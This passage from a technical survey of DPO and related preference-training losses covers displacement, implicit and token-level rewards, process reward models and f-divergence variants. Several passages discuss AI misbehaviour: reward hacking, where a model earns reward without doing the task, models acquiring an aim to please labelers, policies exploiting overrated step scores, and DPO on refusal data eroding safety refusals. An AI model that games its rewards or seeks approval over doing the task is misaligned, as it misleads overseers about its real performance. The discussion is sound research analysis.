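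The theory behind this score assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely. This is a considerable simplification, so the team tested the score. They ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen responses gained probability when the scores were low and lost more of it as the scores rose. The number of edits between the two responses in a pair, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

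### Where the probability goes

The chosen response in the table began with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so its drop in probability is trivial in itself. The kinds of response that gain probability from the same updates matter more. Razin and colleagues began by studying this with one-token answers to a single prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement.

They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". During training, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. When they trained the larger Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to "yes" in lower case or with a leading space. They call this displacement benign when responses of similar worth gain probability, and catastrophic when much worse ones do.

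Preference training can make an answer with the opposite meaning more likely because of how the model scores tokens. Each token has its own vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden embedding. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden embedding along the difference between their two vectors. As a toy example, suppose each vector is a single number measuring negativity, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. The difference, "No" minus "Never", is −1. Adding it to the hidden embedding changes the scores by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Real vectors have many dimensions, and the team often found that the difference pointed largely at right angles to the chosen token's vector rather than against it.

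The same effect made models less safe in a test of safety training. The team took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two responses to every prompt in a benchmark of such requests. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

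For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the label ranked one refusal above another and gave no information about complying. Lowering the probability of the worse refusal made refusals in general less likely and compliant answers more likely. In a policy-gradient run, the policy would at some point have produced these compliant answers, and a competent reward model would have given them low scores. DPO could not make this correction because it doesn't sample and score the policy's own answers during training.

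Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, prevented the damage and raised refusal rates. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement is often harmless, since DPO has made many models better at following instructions. Engineers can't tell from the loss or the margin whether displacement was harmful, so they have to read what the model writes.

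### The reference model as an explanation

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, offer a different account, in which falling rewards are what we should expect. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, the implicit reward is

E[ β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

and a KL divergence is never negative. So once the policy differs from the reference, this average must be below zero. In the three-response example, the log-ratios of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 average −0.33 when weighted by the reference's probabilities. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, the same three numbers average +0.32. Whether implicit rewards look good or bad on average depends on whose responses go into the average.

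Practitioners commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, and the original DPO paper recommends this when no suitable model exists. The chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference, so their average implicit reward should fall during DPO. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw this when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries. The rewards of both chosen and rejected responses declined while the margin between them grew. When they skipped the initial fine-tuning, the chosen rewards stayed above zero.

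The identity is correct, but it constrains only the average reward over the reference model's responses. If labelers compare two samples from the reference model, the average reward across both must fall on fresh samples, but the chosen responses' reward could still rise if the rejected responses' reward falls by more. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that had no prior fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses can therefore make rewards fall, but it isn't necessary, and similarity between the chosen and rejected responses explains cases that the choice of reference doesn't.

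### A recent run, with wrong labels

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) tracked both rewards through a DPO run in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, a paper on finding bad records in training data. They trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on about 160,000 response pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with β at 0.05. At step 1,200 of 1,254, the rewards in a sample of ordinary pairs averaged −0.86 for chosen responses and −1.57 for rejected ones, a margin of 0.72 after rounding. Dividing the chosen reward by β shows that the log-probability of the chosen responses had fallen by about 17 on average. The run started from a base model, apparently without prior fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which would fit the finding of Razin and colleagues.

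An AI judge had judged the recorded preference wrong on 3,869 pairs. On these pairs, the "chosen" reward averaged −1.22 and the "rejected" reward −1.00, a margin of −0.22. Every update on such a pair pushes the model towards the recorded label, but the model still ended up ranking most of these pairs the other way.

Song and colleagues compared each pair's gradient at step 100, when the losses on mislabelled and ordinary pairs were still nearly equal, with the change in the parameters over the next 500 steps. That change worked against 56.7% of the mislabelled pairs, compared with 37.0% of the ordinary ones. A label determines the direction of its own pair's update, but the updates from all the other pairs also affect that pair, and for most mislabelled pairs they outweighed its own.

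A typical ordinary pair has a margin of 0.72 and a weight of 0.33, while a typical mislabelled pair has a margin of −0.22 and a weight of 0.55, so the mislabelled pair has more influence on the update. Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as higher when the reward estimate is wrong, but it is equally high when the estimate is right and the label is wrong.

These labels call for some caution. One AI model judged the training pairs, with no new human annotation. The team had picked most candidates because their labels clashed with those of similar pairs, so some conflict with the rest of the data was built in. A smaller set of 245 errors, found among randomly drawn pairs, also ended with a negative margin (−0.10).

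### Reward as a target

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the common expectation that very capable agents trained by reinforcement learning will seek reward. Turner argues that reward in a policy gradient multiplies an update, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. An agent rewarded for eating pizza might come to want pizza, or something else that usually accompanied it, without coming to want the reward. He proposes "cognition-updater" as a more accurate name for reward and denies that reward expresses how good an outcome is.

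A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradients, methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly and do not plan ahead with a model of the environment. The main objection is that this leaves out many other algorithms. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is clearly right about some systems. A program that predicts the reward of each available action and takes the one with the highest prediction seeks reward in a straightforward sense.

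The essay's title also conflates whether the training algorithm searches for a high-reward policy, which nobody disputes, with whether the resulting policy itself seeks reward. Reward hacking during training, where a model earns reward without doing the task, can't settle the second question, though some critics take it as proof that current language models do seek reward. A policy gradient would reinforce that behaviour whatever the model's goal. Still, by Turner's own definition, a model that reliably chose reward over finishing the task would be a reward optimizer regardless of its internal workings, so the dispute is partly empirical.

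A model trained with DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't act during training. The trainer runs recorded responses through it and computes their probabilities, and no reward follows that an agent could obtain, avoid or tamper with. So it is a mistake to say that such a model seeks the reward it received in training.

Turner's positive claim still holds, because the updates shape whatever computations the model ends up with, but the implicit reward doesn't do the shaping in his sense. A higher reward for a response strengthens the push towards it in a policy gradient, whereas in DPO a higher implicit reward for the chosen response weakens the push, because the weight goes down. The counterpart of the multiplier Ψ is +βσ(−m) for the chosen response and −βσ(−m) for the rejected one, and the label sets the sign. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues likewise write that DPO "does not train a policy to maximize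 reward", and on their account it adjusts the reward and the policy changes along with it.

The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes states that an agent acts to bring about from measures of success by which it learns. An agent whose training has ended can have the first without the second, because it still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback. DPO has a measure of success, which is agreement with the labels. A model could still acquire aims from such training, perhaps including an aim to write what labelers approve of, but the loss would not show whether it had.

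Engineers can also run DPO in rounds, with the current model writing the responses that labelers compare next. The kinds of responses that win comparisons become more common from round to round, whether or not they were actually better. The questions about reward-seeking then apply again, with labelers' approval in place of reward.

### Could the implicit reward be the policy's own goal?

If no one delivers a reward, the remaining candidate is the implicit reward, which the policy itself defines. If a policy did try to maximize this reward, that could mean two things, depending on whether the reward changes as the policy does.

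If it does, the average implicit reward over the policy's own responses equals β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The policy would maximise this by moving as far from the reference as it could, which means putting all its probability on the response that is least likely under the reference. In the three-response example, where the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that response is C. C happens to be the best of the three, but the policy would put all its probability on C even if it were the worst. Maximising the implicit reward in this sense therefore has nothing to do with what people prefer. For a real language model, the least likely response would be some string of gibberish.

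Alternatively, we can freeze the reward at its final values. A policy would then maximize it by always giving the response with the highest log-ratio. But the best policy in the three-response example gives C only 53% of the time, and it gives A, which has the lowest implicit reward, 18% of the time. This behaviour is optimal only once we subtract the KL penalty, which exactly cancels each response's implicit reward, so that no response scores higher than another.

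Computing the implicit reward also requires the reference model's probabilities, which the deployed model doesn't receive. The deployed model could in principle store an approximation of them in its parameters, but we would need evidence about the network's internal workings to show that it does and that it uses the approximation to choose what to write. The formula can't provide that evidence, for the same reason that behaviour alone can't identify a planner and a reward.

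However, the frozen reward can become a target for a second model if engineers use it in an ordinary policy-gradient run. The reward function would stay fixed as that model's behaviour changed, and the model could fail to earn the reward, so Turner's argument and the objections to it would apply in full.

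## Reward for single tokens: reward, value or advantage

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum too:

β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = β log [π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] + β log [π(y₂|x, y₁) / π_ref(y₂|x, y₁)] + …

Rewards for single tokens would be useful, because when a labeler rejects a 300-token answer, the label doesn't show which sentence was at fault. Anyone who has both models can compute the term for each token, but that term isn't necessarily the token's reward. Nobody judged single tokens, and in standard RLHF the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response, yet the terms are nonzero. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues worked out what they measure.

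### Writing as a series of decisions

The original DPO derivation treats a whole response as one action, while the token-level derivation treats each token as an action. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, w is the next token, and the next state s′ is s with w appended. Each token may have a reward r(s, w), and the reward for a response is the sum of its token rewards. The KL penalty also splits into one term per token, so the objective is the same as in the original derivation.

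The value V(s) is the highest score that any policy can reach from s onwards, counting only the rewards and penalties still to come. It is zero once the response has ended. The Q-function, Q(s, w), gives the prospects after a particular next token:

Q(s, w) = r(s, w) + V(s′)

This is the Bellman equation, which expresses the prospects at one step through those at the next. The advantage of a token is Q(s, w) − V(s), or how its prospects compare with those of the state before it. Without a penalty, V(s) would be the largest Q among the possible next tokens. With the KL penalty it is a blend of them all,

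V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(w|s) · exp(Q(s, w)/β), summed over all next tokens w

which is why the literature calls these quantities "soft". The blend approaches the maximum as β shrinks to zero.

Choosing a token under the penalty is the same problem as choosing a response, with Q(s, w) in place of the reward and V(s) in place of β log Z(x). The best policy therefore has the same form as before:

π*(w|s) = π_ref(w|s) · exp((Q(s, w) − V(s))/β)

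Taking logarithms and replacing Q with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives

β log [π*(w|s) / π_ref(w|s)] = r(s, w) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's log-ratio times β therefore equals the token's reward plus the change in value it causes. Adding these terms along a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value at the prompt. That starting value equals β log Z(x), so it cancels as before, which gives the usual DPO loss.

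Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues define Q slightly differently. They include β log π_ref(w|s) in Q, which makes it equal to the logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities. This explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function". With that Q, however, Q − V is β log π(w|s), without the reference term. The paper also calls the log-ratio an optimal advantage, which is correct only if Q excludes the reference term, as it does in this section.

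"From r to Q*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function" proves that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one when each token is treated as an action. The proof works backwards from the end of a response, where the value is zero, and relies on the fact that no state recurs, because each token makes the text longer. It follows that any language model, whether or not it was trained on preferences, is the optimal Q-function for some reward.

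### A two-token example

Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each either "a" or "b". The reference model assigns them equal probability at each position, β is 1, and the only reward is 1 for the response "ab", given at the last token.

After "a", the next token earns 0 or 1 with even odds under the reference, so the value is log(0.5 · e⁰ + 0.5 · e¹), or 0.620. After "b", no reward remains, so the value is 0. At the start, the value is log(0.5 · e^0.620 + 0.5 · e⁰), or 0.357. The best policy writes "a" first 65% of the time, and after an "a" it writes "b" 73% of the time. Its log-ratios are as follows.

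| Response | Reward | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0.643 |
| aa | 0 | 0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| ba | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| bb | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

The first "a" receives no reward but has a reading of 0.263, because it raises the value from 0.357 to 0.620. It has the same reading in "aa", whose reward is 0, because the reading depends on the change in value at that token and not on later tokens. The final "b" of "ab" receives the whole reward of 1 but has a reading of only 0.380, because the value was already 0.620 before it. In every row, the readings add up to the true reward minus the starting value of 0.357.

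### Shaping

Suppose that, in the example, starting with "a" earned 1 immediately and a second "a" after it earned −1. The response "ab" would still total 1 and the other three 0, so the best policy and all the readings in the table would be the same. We therefore can't tell from the readings whether the reward for "ab" came with the first token or the second.

This is a case of potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward with

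r′(s, w) = r(s, w) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one. Designers of reinforcement learning tasks use shaping to give an agent earlier feedback, for instance by adding reward when it gets closer to a goal and subtracting the same amount when it moves away. When the added rewards are summed along a path, all the potentials cancel except those at its two ends. In the example, the potential is 1 after a first "a" and 0 everywhere else.

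In the DPO paper, two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues extend this definition to rewards that differ by shaping, which leaves a free number at every point in the text. This number corresponds to the amount that can be added to every logit at one position without changing the language model's probabilities.

The log-ratio is one member of each class. Its formula is the shaping formula with V as the potential, and under this reward every state has a value of zero. The team proved that every class consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has a member of this form, provided both responses start from the same prompt and run to their end. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that come from adding up rewards for single tokens. But it represents them with an advantage, and the intended reward for each token can't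 be recovered from that advantage.

### Evidence from summaries

These results describe a policy that is optimal for the reward in question. Whether a trained model's readings fall on the right tokens has to be tested, and reinforcement learning calls this problem credit assignment. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested it with Pythia 2.8B, the model they had trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. In their main example, the writer of the post has a job offer of 38,000 dollars and wonders whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary and introduced two errors, changing the offer to 250,000 dollars and the entry-level job to a management position. They then coloured every token by its log-ratio.

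The colours marked both errors. After the false salary, the readings stayed close to those in the correct summary until the second error, so the first error did not lower the readings for every later token. Two more examples in the appendix, with an invented "busted knee" and an "iPhone", gave the same result. Three hand-made cases with glaring errors can't show how often the readings are wrong, and the team calls the evidence qualitative and asks for a larger study.

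A second test concerns search, which some systems use to improve a model's output. They train a separate value function and use it to look for a continuation with high reward. By the formulas above, the rewards, reference terms and final value along a partial response add up to the starting value plus β times the log-probability under the optimal policy. The starting value is the same for every candidate, so searching for the most probable text under a DPO policy should have the same effect without an extra model. A simple method is beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial responses in parallel.

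The team trained models with three settings of β and tested them on 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one labelers had preferred. Searching with five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over one beam. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation, the usual result of searching too hard against an imperfect reward. That is plausible, but they searched only with DPO models. Beam search might have helped the reference model as well, in which case the gain would be little evidence of a learned reward.

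### Reward or regret

So far, labelers have compared responses by their total reward, and the advantage has come out of the algebra. On a rival account, people judge something closer to advantage in the first place. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which deals with agents whose labelers compare short segments of behaviour. The standard model assumes that a labeler adds up the reward within each segment, a sum known as the partial return. The alternative is that the labeler judges regret, or how far the segment fell short of the best possible behaviour. Where actions have certain effects,

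regret = V(first state) − [reward in the segment + V(last state)]

and this equals the sum of the advantages along the segment with its sign reversed. Here V is the ordinary optimal value, without a KL penalty.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent finishes. Two segments of two steps each have a partial return of −2. One follows the best route and has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because it ends two steps further from finishing than it began. Under the standard model, a labeler would be indifferent between them, which is hard to believe.

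The 2022 paper proves that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret determines the set of optimal policies, while preferences based on partial return may not. Regret also fitted a dataset of human preferences better and needed fewer labels. The paper leaves tests with deep learning to future work, so its results are not evidence about how people compare chatbot answers. The regret model also assumes a lot about labelers, who must have some idea of how well the agent could do from the point where each segment stops.

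If people do judge regret, an engineer who fits a "reward" to their choices has learned an approximation of the optimal advantage. The fitting procedure is the same because both models have the same mathematical form, a function summed over steps inside σ. Knox and colleagues find that using this advantage as a reward does little harm in principle. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action a negative one, so the best immediate choice is also the best in the long run. Reinforcement learning is unnecessary, since picking the action with the highest advantage is already optimal. But errors in the fit can cause trouble. If the best action in some state gets a learned advantage above zero, an agent may accumulate reward by going round in a loop.

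Text contains no loops, but a second model that received the soft advantage as reward, with no KL penalty, could still gain simply by writing more. This is because some token has a positive log-ratio wherever a policy differs from its reference. In the two-token example, the best tokens have soft advantages of 0.263 and 0.380, not 0.

The two accounts give identical predictions for the usual preference data. Knox and colleagues show that this holds when both segments start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) states the same equivalence. Two complete responses to one prompt meet all three conditions. The value at the prompt cancels and the value at the end is zero, so only the difference in total reward remains. The total log-ratio of a response can therefore be read as either a reward or an advantage,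 because the two differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt. For a single token, the difference between reward and advantage does not cancel.

Whether the score is a reward or an advantage does matter in conversations. Labelers often compare two possible next replies, and engineers then train the model to give the reply with the highest score, disregarding later turns. If the score is a reward, this is short-sighted, because a clarifying question that leads to a much better answer may score lower than a mediocre immediate answer. If labelers have already considered where each reply leads, the score is an advantage and choosing the highest is correct. Knox and colleagues offer this as a better justification for what engineers already do. It holds only if labelers look ahead, and engineers can't tell from the scores alone whether they do.

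Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues turned the regret model into a training method in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023). In reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, the optimal advantage is the policy's log-probability times a constant. Substituting this into the regret model gives a loss on the policy, much like DPO's, without a learned reward function or reinforcement learning. Because the regret model compares advantages directly, the method also covers segments that start in different states, where the cancellation in DPO would fail. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) restates the case for the method, arguing that people may not judge by summed reward and that the reinforcement learning step is difficult. On this view, the trained policy contains an advantage function but no separate reward.

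### Step scores from outcome labels

Scores for parts of a response are useful in mathematics and coding, where a long solution can fail because of one wrong step. An outcome reward model scores only the finished solution, while a process reward model scores each step and normally needs a label for each one. Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd labels each step automatically by generating several continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer. For a solution with 10 steps, 8 continuations per step means generating 80 extra continuations.

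Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from outcome labels alone. They use the implicit reward r̂(x, y) as the outcome reward and train π so that this number separates right solutions from wrong ones. DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions is one way to do it. Another is the cross-entropy loss, which takes single solutions with a label l of 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

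−l · log σ(r̂(x, y)) − (1 − l) · log(1 − σ(r̂(x, y)))

A step's score is then the part of the sum that comes from its tokens. Yuan and colleagues call this score an implicit process reward and define it as the Q-value after the step minus the Q-value before it.

Their main proposition is that, for any pair of language models, the log-ratio summed up to some point in a response equals β log E[exp(r̂/β)], where E is the average over the ways the reference model might finish the response. In the two-token example, a response that starts with "a" has a total r̂ of −0.357 or 0.643. The plain average of these is 0.143, and the exponential average is 0.263, which is the log-ratio for "a". The exponential average always lies between the plain average and the maximum, and is closer to the maximum when β is small.

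Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes their scores more accurate than Math-Shepherd's, which are too high if one lucky continuation counts as success and too low if a weak model rarely finds the answer. The argument is weaker than it looks because all the averages in the proposition are of the model's own r̂. If r̂ is wrong about continuations it never saw in training, the step scores will be wrong too.

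With the cross-entropy loss, σ(r̂) is not in general the probability that a solution is right. The loss is computed on each solution separately, so an offset that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels. If a problem is so easy that every solution is right, a high r̂ for all of them would lower the loss, but the average r̂ over the reference model's own responses cannot exceed zero. The scores may still put solutions to the same problem in a sensible order.

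In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, and the team trained scorers from the same model. Each scorer then picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, judging each solution by its weakest step. Averaged over the three models that wrote these solutions, the DPO scorer picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time and the cross-entropy scorer 48.4%. The team's own version of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% and used about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy scorer. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not help, though the team warns that those labels were noisy.

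Before the training, the Llama model already reached 45.8% with its plain log-probabilities as scores. Leaving out the reference model when scoring did not lower performance, so the benchmark gives little support to the log-ratio in particular.

The trained scorers are still language models, so they can also attempt the problems. The original Llama model solved 45.2% of a 500-problem set, but it solved only 25.8% after DPO and 28.6% after cross-entropy training. These two trained models were the best scorers, yet they solved the fewest problems. Since every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, that reward evidently ranked Llama's solutions well but gave too high a reward to what the new policy would write.

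### Step scores in reinforcement learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores to train another model, the policy, with a method called PRIME. The policy and the scorer begin as copies of one fine-tuned model. In each round, the policy writes four solutions per problem, and an automatic checker labels each one right or wrong. The scorer computes a log-ratio for every token and is trained on the same labels with a cross-entropy loss. The policy update combines the token scores with the checker's labels, each measured against the average for the other solutions to that problem.

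PRIME trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 240 steps, after which it averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. The same reinforcement learning with the checker alone averaged 36.9%, and it needed 2.5 times as many steps to reach a given training reward. Updating the scorer during the run was essential. A scorer first trained on extra solutions did worse than one that began as a fresh copy of the starting model.

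Cui and colleagues also found that the scorer works better as a source of token rewards than as a value model, which estimates future reward. In theory, the two uses are closely related. The sum of the token scores from some point to the end equals the response's total score minus the total up to that point. Like an ordinary advantage, this estimates the outcome minus a baseline. In practice, errors add up along with the scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method based on the premise that such sums amplify errors in the process rewards, which lets a model exploit steps with undeservedly high scores.

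*AgentRM* (2025) applies the same formula to agents that act in several steps. It replaces the right-or-wrong label with the share of the task completed and explicitly defines the score for an action as an advantage.

### The total does not fix the parts

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that training constrains only the total score for a finished response, while users rely on the scores of individual tokens. Many ways of dividing the total among tokens fit the same labels, so they call the token scores "weakly identified".

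Under the proposition of Yuan and colleagues, the totals determine every part exactly if we know the totals of all possible responses. Suppose instead that the data contain only one comparison in the two-token example, "ab" over "bb". The policy in the table gives "ab" the readings 0.263 and 0.380. Another policy might choose its first token at random, then write "b" 95% of the time after an "a" and 35% of the time after a "b". Its readings for "ab" are 0 and 0.643. Both policies give the same totals for "ab" and "bb", so they have the same loss. Their totals differ only for "aa" and "ba", which nobody compared. For real text, the comparisons leave out nearly all possible responses, so the division among tokens depends on how the network happens to generalise.

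As a remedy, Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it differently. At every point in a solution, they train the average log-ratio per token so far to predict whether the solution will be correct. A step's score is then the change it makes to the summed log-ratio. They caution that this change is neither a difference in probability nor an unbiased estimate of future reward.

They compared scorers on picking the best solution and on ProcessBench, a test of locating errors in worked solutions.

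| Scorer | Best-of-N, 0.6B model | ProcessBench, 0.6B model | Best-of-N, 8B model | ProcessBench, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Cross-entropy on outcomes | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Trained at every point | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

The best-of-N columns give the percentage of right answers on two mathematics benchmarks, and the ProcessBench columns give an F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all three scorers choose among finished solutions equally well, but the two trained only on totals are about three points worse at finding errors. With the smallest model, the gap is over eleven points. This fits the objection, but the solutions in ProcessBench also have a different format from those in training, as Gao and colleagues stress. The table therefore doesn't show whether the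 gap comes from a bad division of the total among tokens or a general failure on unfamiliar text.

Treating the scores as advantages also worked better here than treating them as values. For every implicit scorer, the log-ratio over a step's own tokens located errors better than the running total up to the end of the step.

In the team's reinforcement learning reruns, PRIME scored higher than training with the checker alone on both Qwen3 models, by 0.7 and 0.9 points, and lower on both Llama 3.2 models, by 0.3 and 0.6. Adding token scores from a DPO model improved results on two of the four models and worsened them on the other two. Scores trained at every point improved on the checker alone for all four, but by at most 2.8 points, and by only 0.1 on the larger Llama model. These results suggest that the gain depends on the base model, but they don't overturn PRIME's original result, because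 they come from a competitor's reruns on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

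## How other preference losses change what counts as the reward

DPO's reward is a log-ratio because RLHF uses a KL divergence as its penalty. Solving the KL-penalized problem for the reward gives β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. A different penalty gives a different formula, so the same policy implies different rewards under different losses. Some losses also drop the reference model, the preference pairs or the reinforcement learning problem, which makes it less clear what the policy's reward is, or whether it has one.

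### Other penalties

The KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, which average a convex function f(u) over the reference model's responses, where u is the probability ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, used a general f-divergence in the RLHF objective and named the resulting loss f-DPO.

The best policy still has to balance reward against penalty. Moving a little probability towards a response gains its reward and costs β times the slope of f at u, so reward minus cost must be the same for every response to the prompt:

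r(x, y) = β f′(u) + an offset that depends only on the prompt

The offset cancels in a comparison, as β log Z(x) does in DPO, and the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β f′(u⁺) − β f′(u⁻) )

For the usual KL penalty, f(u) is u log u and f′(u) is log u + 1, which gives DPO. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), has f′(u) = −1/u. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically, has f′(u) = log [2u / (1 + u)].

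These formulas assign very different rewards to the same change in probability. With β at 1, a response that becomes ten times as likely gains 2.30 in reward under DPO, 0.90 under forward KL and 0.60 under Jensen–Shannon. A response that becomes ten times less likely loses 2.30, 9.00 and 1.70 respectively. No response can gain more than 1 under forward KL or 0.69 under Jensen–Shannon, so a large reward margin under either must come mostly from making the rejected response less likely.

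In the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best policy under forward KL assigns probabilities of about 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566. Its values of −1/u rise in steps of 1, as the rewards do. Its log-ratios rise by 0.55 and then by 1.34, so applying DPO's formula to this policy would give the wrong reward gaps. Given enough data and a flexible enough policy, all these losses fit the same reward gaps to the same choices, but the penalty determines which policy has those gaps and which formula recovers them.

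Researchers usually change the penalty to get more varied answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents f-DPO as a response to the ordinary KL penalty's tendency to concentrate a model on a few kinds of answer. Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data with several penalties. The ordinary KL penalty gave the highest alignment accuracy (67.2%) and the lowest entropy (12.25), a measure of variety. Jensen–Shannon was close on both, at 66.8% and 12.31. Forward KL reached an entropy of 13.01, but its accuracy fell to 54.3%.

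The inversion doesn't work for every divergence. Wang and colleagues require that f′ be undefined at u = 0, which ensures that the best policy gives every response a nonzero probability. The χ² divergence, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)², fails this condition. With that penalty and β = 0.5, the best policy in the three-response example assigns probabilities of 0, 0.36 and 0.64. The policy would be the same if A's reward were −100, so nobody could recover A's reward from it.

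### A penalty against overrated responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, wanted the χ² divergence anyway, because it grows much faster than KL when the policy puts probability where the reference puts little. They repaired the inversion by penalising both divergences at once. In the resulting loss, χPO, the log-ratio gives way to

β (u + log u)

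and the loss clips the margin to a fixed range. For unlikely responses this is nearly the same as DPO's reward, but for likely ones the added u takes over. With β at 1, a response that becomes ten times as likely gains 11.3, where DPO would credit it with 2.3.

Because the reward rises so steeply with u, a small increase in probability is enough to match the labelers' choices. If the rewards span a range of 2 and β is 0.1, the best policy under KL can make a response up to about 485 million times as likely as the reference does. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 18 times. In the three-response example with β at 1, the best policy under the mixed penalty gives the responses probabilities of 0.326, 0.335 and 0.339, compared with 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 under KL alone.

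Huang and colleagues argue that preference training on a fixed dataset needs this caution. The learned reward is unreliable for responses that the reference model rarely generates, because few of them appear in the comparisons. A weak penalty lets the policy move towards the ones that the reward overrates. They prove that χPO does about as well as any policy whose responses the data cover adequately. The known guarantees for DPO depend instead on how well the data cover every policy that training could reach.

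The proof assumes that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the best policy. Its error bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and Huang and colleagues attribute this growth to the Bradley–Terry model. The guarantee is the same for any positive weight γ on the KL term, but each weight gives a different reward formula, u + γ log u. The guarantee therefore supports including a χ² term in the penalty but doesn't show which formula is the right reward.

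### KTO: one response at a time

Feedback often concerns a single response, which someone approves or rejects. There is then no second response to cancel the prompt-only offset. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, supply a reference point instead. For one response, their loss is

λ_D · [1 − σ(β(log u − z₀))] if the response is desirable

λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − log u))] if it is undesirable

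where z₀ is KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. The weights λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default, set how much each kind of response counts.

The idea comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. The theory holds that people see outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, feel each further gain or loss less, and mind losses more than equal gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's gambling experiments, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO keeps the reference point and the diminishing sensitivity to further gains and losses, but replaces prospect theory's curve with σ for numerical stability. With both weights at 1, KTO has no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a curve fitted to monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't match how people judge text.

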